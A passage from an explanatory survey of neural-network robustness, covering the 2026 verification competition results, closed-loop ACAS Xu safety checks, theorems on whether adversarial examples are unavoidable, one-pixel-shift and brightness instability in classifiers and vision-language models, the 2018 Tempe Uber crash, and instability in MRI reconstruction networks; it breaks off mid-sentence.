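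*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set about two tiny text classifiers. Without that set, the winner solved 91%. The winner's 3,164 solved problems include 1,182 for which it found a counterexample rather than proving stability.

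The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, took two months to build with an AI coding assistant that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.8.

| Networks | Coefficients | Inputs | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
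| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems show the progress best. In 2017 Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds, excluding start-up, for each of the first 45 proofs in the published results. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. On a set of malware classifiers, however, the same tool proved 120 of 121, so some networks hardly need a complete search.

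The result for VGG-16, a large network for photographs, covers only 18 properties, some of which let only a single pixel change, so it shows less progress in scale than the network's size suggests. The results were worst for the road-sign classifiers, whose weights and internal values are mostly rounded to ±1. No tool proved any stability property for them.

The people who propose problems often leave out the easy ones, so these percentages don't measure how stable networks are in general. Kaulen's experiment is more informative. He used six image networks that their designers had trained to be easy to verify, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Of the 60,000 checks, 5% ran out of time.

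One of these networks classified 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The tool proved that 35.5% of the images were both correctly classified and stable when every colour value could change by up to 8 grey levels, and it ran out of time on 1.3%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.5% and 36.8%. The low figure is due almost entirely to the network, since a better verifier could raise it by at most 1.3 percentage points. Networks trained on attacked images score about 74% against known attacks of this size, but that is only an upper bound on their true robust accuracy.

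Another network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.0% of images were proven to stay correctly classified when every colour value may change by up to 2 grey levels. Such a proof covers brightening the whole image by one grey level, but not changing a single colour value by 36. The margin certificates at a Euclidean distance of 36/255 cover the second change but not the first.

### The proof covers a region that someone chose

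Proving that a network is stable around 10,000 test images doesn't establish whether it is stable around the next image from a camera. If the camera's images resemble the test images, the network will probably be stable around a similar share of them, but the proofs don't show which ones. One could run the verifier on each new image, but Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification takes too much computation for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

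Katz and colleagues also considered proving stability for all inputs at once. They joined two copies of a network, gave them slightly different inputs, and checked whether the outputs could differ by more than a stated amount. This doubles the number of neurons and means searching beyond a small region, and they succeeded only with small networks. The check also has to compare scores rather than labels, because some nearly identical inputs will always get different labels.

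The ACAS Xu properties avoid the problem because an engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of five numbers, whereas nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make up a picture of a pedestrian. Some researchers describe the region with a second network that generates images. One set of problems in the competition uses such a generator to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and refuting 8. The proofs depend on how well the generator imitates real slanting.

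The text classifiers show how hard it can be to choose a region. One is meant to detect users asking a chatbot whether it is a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662.

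A counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only the small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Good single decisions can still end in a collision

Proofs about ACAS Xu usually cover a single advisory, but the system gives a new one every second while both aircraft keep moving. Whether they collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories. A proof that the system turns when another aircraft is directly ahead doesn't show that the turn is early enough or that the next advisory won't reverse it.

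Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

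They rounded positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps before passing them to the networks. The networks then receive only finitely many inputs in any bounded region, so it is possible to run them on every one. Unlike a grid of tests, this leaves no gaps between the points, because the rounding is part of the system under test.

They then worked backwards from collisions, defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation:

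1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on the rounded earlier states and keep only those where they would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

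The rounded system is safe if every set runs out of earlier states, but it has a path to a collision if any set leads back to the starting distance. Bak and Tran then used finer steps until they found cases where the original, unrounded system also collides.

These were early prototype networks, and the result doesn't show how often such encounters would occur. But it shows that years of proofs about single advisories had not established that the system achieves its main purpose. Bak and Tran could guarantee that the rounded version was safe under stricter assumptions about the speed of the system's own aircraft.

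Verifiers can check some closed-loop systems directly if the system is small. The 2026 competition included 12 problems that combine a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a network that marks which states are safe. The property must hold for every state within stated limits, and part of it is that the system never leaves the safe set. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. The systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs depend on the accuracy of the model of how each system moves.

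### Exact proofs and inexact programs

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so a program can give the wrong label even when the proof is correct. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced about 0.008 apart. Suppose a verifier proves that class A scores 8.003 and class B scores 8.001. Both scores round to 8, and software that breaks ties in favour of the class listed first will answer B if B is listed before A.

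The verifier also rounds its calculations. Exact arithmetic was too slow for Reluplex, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this made errors less likely but did not guarantee correct results.

VNN-COMP used to allow for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline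 cases may still give different results on another computer.

A designer can protect against rounding errors by demanding proof that the margin stays above the largest possible rounding error, not just above zero. The designer then needs a reliable limit on the rounding error of the actual program, including any effect of running it on different hardware. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which it uses for large networks.

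Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools at least once gave an answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool with a known bug, had 955. The winner's failure came on a set of problems in which researchers had hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

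False proofs are harder to catch on ordinary problems. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but refuting a claimed proof requires finding a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, whereas the winner proved 123. This may be a real advance, but the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof there, because the people who proposed these problems had removed most cases with adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten answers on other problems that counted as incorrect.

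Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that verifiers should produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues still list this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

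## 2018 to 2026: whether instability is unavoidable

Training has made networks more stable, but small changes to many images still fool even the best of them. Since 2018 several groups of mathematicians have tried to prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorems, which hold for particular kinds of data or network, show that stability can require an extremely low error rate, a much larger network, or some loss of accuracy. None shows that an accurate classifier of photographs must be vulnerable to small changes.

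### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with 500 input numbers. Each input lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to say which. Suppose it is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, with $p$ at least one half. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is then at most about

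$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions.

On a sphere with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any given equator. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. If errors cover 1% of the sphere, they are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. Even that cap reaches down to a height of 0.10, so most points are close to it. Ford and colleagues used the same relation for noisy images, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the size of the noise.

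Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in 10 million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million random tests, yet a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The theorem puts no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, and this task has one. A program that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right, and its label doesn't change if the input moves by less than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gets a nearly perfect robust classifier from the data alone. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer sphere, so linking all pairs closer than roughly 1.5 joins the inner points into one large cluster and leaves the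 outer points isolated.

Gilmer's own experiments also suggest that training is at fault. A simpler network, which squares its internal values, classifies a point by whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

exceeds 1, where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points produced such values. Training on one million left 325 of the 500 outside the range, though the estimated error rate was only $10^{-20}$, because the wrong coefficients average out at a typical point. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect network and kept training, errors came back within 1,000 steps. The training loss is an average, so it can fall while the worst case gets worse.

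For real images, the connection between error rate and distance to the nearest error is much looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so an error rate of about 1% doesn't force errors to be nearly that close.

### Data that fill the space

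Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose $n$ pixels run from 0 to 1. They take any classifier and a class whose label it gives to at most half of all possible images. Let $U$ be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. Then at least a share

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

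of the class's images either get the wrong label or lie within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different label.

The other labels cover at least half of the space, and nearly all of the space lies within a short distance of any set that large. Images of the class could be safe only if they were concentrated in the tiny volume that remains, and $U$ limits how concentrated they can be.

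With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the share is 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels. But $U = 1$ means that all possible images are equally likely, so a typical image would look like static. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image is instead confined to one half of its range, $U$ is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 9.3. The Euclidean norm of a typical MNIST digit is also about 9, so a change that large could erase the digit.

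The theorem also counts label changes where the true class changes too, which even a perfect classifier must make. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this loose definition of an adversarial example from a stricter one, which requires the classifier to mislabel the altered input.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that more pixels don't by themselves make a network easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies both the unavoidable distance and the norm of the image by $b$, so their ratio doesn't change. Tanay and Griffin had found the same pattern in a linear classifier. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 images, which contain 3,072 numbers, with digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, which they attribute at least partly to the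 greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

One way to allow for the structure of real images is to assume that a smooth function generates them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start with $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and turn them into an image with a generator whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least a share

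$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}$$

of the images lie within $\eta$ of an image with another label. At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If they scale the images to have the same average length as the random numbers, that length is about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, a change of 2 is then a fifth of a typical image when $d = 100$, but only a fiftieth when $d = 10{,}000$.

They used generators with $d = 100$ to estimate the limit for two sets of small photographs. The table shows how large a change is enough to relabel a quarter of the images, as a percentage of a typical image's norm.

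| Images | Upper limit for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 36% | 1.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Even the adversarially trained network fell short of the limit by a factor of 50. The theorem therefore left room for improvement, and it can't explain why the networks of 2018 were so fragile.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human vision. If a smooth generator with very many random inputs produced all natural images, tiny changes to those images would fool people. They conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator.

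Later work suggests that these theorems explain only part of the problem. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the geometric effect from real datasets and concludes that it is not the only reason networks are vulnerable. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) notes that natural images may occupy a set with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when the data are concentrated in a small enough part of the space. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which apply to data that are spread out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also expresses doubt that the bound for spheres alone explains adversarial examples in practice, and suggests that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find.

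### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. The table gives these distances in the maximum norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Size of attack considered | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
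|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Gaps this wide leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and stable on these images. With two classes $A$ and $B$, let the score be

$$h(x) = \operatorname{dist}(x, A) - \operatorname{dist}(x, B),$$

where each term is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of that class. The classifier answers $A$ when $h$ is negative. Moving $x$ by $t$ changes each distance by at most $t$, so it changes $h$ by at most $2t$. If the closest images of different classes are $2r$ apart, $h$ is $-2r$ or lower at every image in $A$, and the label cannot change within $r$. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or 27 grey levels, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 8.

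This refutes the idea that the images themselves force a classifier to be either inaccurate or steep. But the function $h$ classifies an image by comparing its raw pixels with those of images already labelled, which is a poor way to recognise new ones. Methods of this kind classify well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that fail to make networks smooth or fail to generalise well, and found that adding dropout to robust training helped.

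### When accuracy and stability conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with a probability of 95% and $-y$ otherwise, and many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

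With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each feature alone is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03, and the classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

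No classifier can get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is $1 - \delta$, its accuracy against this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. To be more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attacker causes errors by creating the same contradiction when the strong feature is right.

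The conflict depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.01, the average is still two standard deviations on the right side, and the classifier that uses it remains 97.7% accurate. The task is also built so that no robust feature is right more than 95% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs do contain predictive but fragile patterns, though people don't seem to need them to identify most photographs.

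Yang and colleagues replied that such a conflict need not arise for images, because the classes are well separated. Their measurements cannot establish this, since with thousands of dimensions a finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. If one drew 60,000 inputs from the task above, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the size of the attack. The sample would easily pass Yang's test, yet the conflict would still apply to new inputs. Human performance is therefore better evidence than the measured distances that a classifier can be both accurate and stable on new photographs.

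### The price of fitting noise smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network must be to fit its data smoothly. They consider $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each, spread out much as they would be on a sphere of radius 1, and labels that contain some random noise. If a network with $p$ coefficients of limited size fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithms, at least

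$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ labels normally takes only about $n$ coefficients, but fitting them with a slope that stays moderate takes about $nd$.

The reason is again geometric. On data of this kind, most values of a function with slope $L$ lie within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of their average. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, matches the noise in $n$ labels is therefore roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ coefficients can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the formula.

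CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If the theorem's assumptions held and we ignored the constants, the minimum steepness would be about ten times as high for a network with 1.5 million coefficients as for one with 154 million. ImageNet has 1.2 million images of 150,528 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 180 billion.

Real images probably need far fewer coefficients than this because their pixels don't vary independently. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 50 directions, $nd$ would be 2.5 million. A designer can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise, for example by correcting mislabelled images or stopping training early. Having enough coefficients doesn't guarantee a smooth network, because training may not produce one. The theorem is consistent with Khromov and Singh's finding that very wide networks have gentler slopes than networks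 barely large enough to fit their data.

### A network of fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, claim to explain why deep learning produces unstable networks even though stable ones exist. They fix the number of layers and units in a ReLU network. For certain tasks with enough data, every network of that size makes errors on inputs extremely close to some of the examples, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

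They constructed the tasks for the proof. In a simple version, the examples have numbers $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and two coordinates:

$$x_1 = \frac{1}{k + 1/2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is odd,} \\ \delta & \text{if } k \text{ is even.} \end{cases}$$

Odd examples belong to one class and even examples to the other. The true class depends only on $x_1$ and flips each time $x_1$ passes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But a tiny network can classify every example correctly by computing $x_2/\delta$. Changing $x_2$ by $\delta$ then flips the network's label without changing the true class. The proof works however small $\delta$ is.

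The stable alternative is to follow $x_1$. Along a line, a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and its size limits their number. Once the data contain more alternations than the network has pieces, the network can't follow them all. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training can help on these tasks while the network's size stays fixed. They point out that the instability comes from a predictive but unstable feature, as in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

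The theorem applies only once there is an enormous amount of data. If the hidden layers have $N_1, N_2, \dots$ units, the number of training and test examples together must be at least

$$C\,\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots\big]^{3/2}.$$

For three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the bracket is about $3 \times 10^{13}$. The constant $C$ in the proof is about 4 million, so the dataset size required to guarantee just one unstable example is about $10^{20}$. A sharper proof might reduce $C$, but even with $C = 1$ the required size would be over 25 million times the number of images in ImageNet's training set.

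The larger network's stability is also very weak. With $10^{20}$ examples, the proof guarantees stability only within a distance of less than $10^{-100}$. A better proof could not make this distance useful at every example, because the true classes alternate ever faster as $x_1$ approaches zero. In a sample of that size, some examples would almost certainly lie within $10^{-70}$ of a point where the true class changes, and even a perfect classifier would have to change its label there.

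In their introduction, Bastounis and colleagues suggest that current AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors" because they lack robustness. They cite the European Commission's outline of April 2021, which required a "high level of robustness, security and accuracy" from high-risk systems. The theorem adds little support for this suggestion. The outline did not require systems to be free of blind spots, and the law that the EU adopted in 2024 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Whether a system meets that requirement depends on how it behaves in its intended use.

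Their second theorem shows that for some training sets, a network that fits the data exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find it with probability above one half. The difficulty arises when the algorithm can read its inputs only to finite precision. However many digits it reads, it may be unable to determine whether $x_2$ is zero or extremely small, and a small network can fit the data only if $x_2$ is not zero. Stored images don't have this problem, because their pixel values are exact whole numbers.

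*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) removes one limitation of the first theorem. It describes a large family of tasks for which a stable and accurate network exists within the chosen architecture but can still be extremely hard to find and verify. A larger network would therefore not always solve the problem. However, these tasks too are theoretical constructions, and the result does not show that recognising pedestrians is one of them.

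### What the theorems leave possible

None of these results rules out a pedestrian detector that gets nearly all ordinary images right and gives an image the same label after changes that people can't see. Such a detector might need many more coefficients than today's networks, or it might have to ignore some patterns that improve accuracy on ordinary images.

Perfect robust accuracy is impossible when the allowed perturbations are large enough to change an image's true class. This seems to happen on CIFAR-10 when every colour value can change by up to 8 grey levels. But the best networks still score about 15 percentage points below Bartoldson's estimate for people, and no theorem explains that gap.

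A proof that a stable classifier exists doesn't give designers a way to build one. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* offers no general algorithm, and it cites work showing that finding a robust classifier can take an impractical amount of computation even when one exists. Nobody has proved that the search is this hard for ordinary photographs, but no known training method produces classifiers as robust as those proved to exist.

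## 2018 to 2026: what blind spots do to reliability in operation

Nobody yet knows how to train an image classifier without blind spots, so anyone deploying one has to ask how often ordinary use will encounter them. Moving the camera by a single pixel changes a few per cent of labels even in strong recent networks. The danger depends on how common the affected inputs are, how long each error lasts, and how the rest of the system responds to it. Most research on robustness measures the distance to the nearest error, which is a poor guide to all three.

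### Moving the picture by one pixel

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for changes that would fool a network. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, instead made the same tiny change to every image. They cropped a square from each ImageNet photograph, took a second crop one pixel away diagonally, and compared the network's labels for the two crops. The labels differed for 5% to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When Azulay and Weiss shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label for up to 29% of the images. Photographs with wide black borders are unusual, so the lower figures are the better guide to ordinary use.

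These networks apply the same filters at every position, but shifting an image can still change their answer because most of them save computation by keeping only every second value after some layers. Suppose a filter outputs 1 where there is an ear and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only the even positions. The total response is 1 if the ear is at an even position, but 0 after a one-pixel shift. Blurring before discarding values, by mixing each value with its neighbours in the proportions ¼, ½, ¼, gives a total of ½ in both cases. Azulay and Weiss found that blurring only partly solves the problem in real networks.

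A one-pixel shift is invisible but large in the Euclidean norm, because every pixel takes its neighbour's value. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 grey levels, the perturbation to a 224 × 224 photograph has a norm of about 15. LipNeXt's certificates for ImageNet reach a norm of 1, so they don't cover a camera movement this small.

Larger training sets have reduced the problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered on the other side. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 2.4% of images with DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs, and for 5.6% with open-CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. At least one of the allowed one-pixel shifts changed the label for 6.6% of images with DINOv2 and 14.6% with open-CLIP.

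Shifman and Weiss also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. A simple formula scores every possible crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels as before. This cut DINOv2's share of unstable images from 6.6% to 1.3%, but also lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. Other researchers have changed the network itself. For example, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer that resists shifts of a fraction of a pixel better than several standard ones.

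### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted 560 pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving the pixels that left one side to the other. GPT-4o's answer changed under at least one shift for 19% of the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A typical single shift changed 7% to 8% of the answers.

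Average accuracy can hide these changes. In one experiment in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), shifting the pictures turned 694 of the right answers from a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, into wrong ones and 618 of its wrong answers into right ones. These changes nearly cancel, so average accuracy would have differed little. They could still cause problems for a control system, which may have to act on each answer as it arrives.

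In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on physics questions with pictures. They made up to 15 slightly brighter or darker versions of each picture and counted the pictures for which at least one version changed a model's answer.

| Model | Correct on original pictures | Answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
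| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The chance that a single change of brightness flips GPT-5.5's answer is between 0.64% and 9.6%. The lower figure assumes that each affected picture flipped only once in 15 tries, and the higher one that it flipped every time. Some of the flips may have nothing to do with brightness, because hosted models such as GPT-5.5 can give different answers to the same picture. Jung and colleagues removed all randomness from the runs of the two open models, Qwen and Gemma.

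More accurate models flipped less often in this comparison, but Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate and no steadier. Different models also tend to flip on the same pictures. Of the 41 pictures on which GPT-5.5 flipped, the much smaller Qwen model also flipped on 31. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than one would expect from its own error rate.

### From one video frame to the next

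In 2014, commenters on Slashdot hoped that a blind spot would vanish within a frame or two as the camera moved. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) provide relevant data in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four people removed every neighbouring frame that looked noticeably different from the original one. A network got credit for a clip only if it labelled all the remaining frames correctly.

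Requiring networks to be right about the whole clip, rather than a single frame, lowered the median score by 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. Detectors, which must also locate the object, lost about 14 points on their standard score. Adversarial training helped little. A network trained to resist attacks lost somewhat less accuracy than an ordinary one, but it was right about the whole clip only 40.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary network.

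The same data show how long errors last. The best network on the first set mislabelled 15.2% of the single frames and made at least one error in 29.8% of the clips. If errors in different frames were independent, about 97% of the clips would have contained one, so the errors clearly weren't independent. If the single frames are typical, the network was wrong in about half the frames of the clips that contained an error. Many of these errors will involve objects that the network can't recognise, so errors due to narrow blind spots may be briefer.

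Pedestrians can also flicker in a network's output. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) shows a driving sequence in which a pedestrian walks behind roadside bushes. One network loses the pedestrian in the seventh frame, finds them in the eighth and loses them again in the ninth. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, points out that tests on still images do not reveal such flicker.

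### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. According to the report, the road was dry and had street lighting.

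The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. At 40 miles an hour, that is about 100 metres. The software then switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Every time the label changed, it discarded the positions it had recorded for her, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's summary of the case. Estimating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software kept treating her as stationary while she walked into the car's path.

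About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. It then classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan, and at 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency. But Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which held back any braking for one second in case of a false alarm, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. The car travelled about 18 metres in that second. It had been about 21 metres from her when the software detected the emergency. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour, so immediate full braking could have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 miles an hour.

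Other safeguards were missing. According to PBL's post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. The human operator was watching a video on her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

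The crash is weak evidence about blind spots in the strict sense. Herzberg's image changed a great deal as the car approached, so the label changes were not caused by differences too small to see. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports. But the crash shows how other software can turn a changing label into a fatal error. A tracker that kept her past positions when the label changed would have recorded that something was crossing the road. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

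### When the output is an image

Instability can also be dangerous in a network that doesn't output a label. A magnetic resonance scanner records measurements, and software computes an image from them. Recording fewer measurements shortens the scan, and a network can learn to fill in what is missing. The image it outputs varies continuously with the measurements, so the 2014 complaint about discontinuous decisions does not apply.

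In *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six image-reconstruction networks and found three kinds of failure. They searched for nearly invisible perturbations and found some that could produce severe false structures in the image. Small details, such as a tumour, could disappear. Some networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training.

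Part of the problem lies in the measurements. Let $A$ be the matrix that turns a picture $x$ into measurements $Ax$, and let $z$ be a detail, such as a small lesion, that hardly affects them. A method $\Psi$ that reconstructs the picture correctly both with and without the detail has to satisfy

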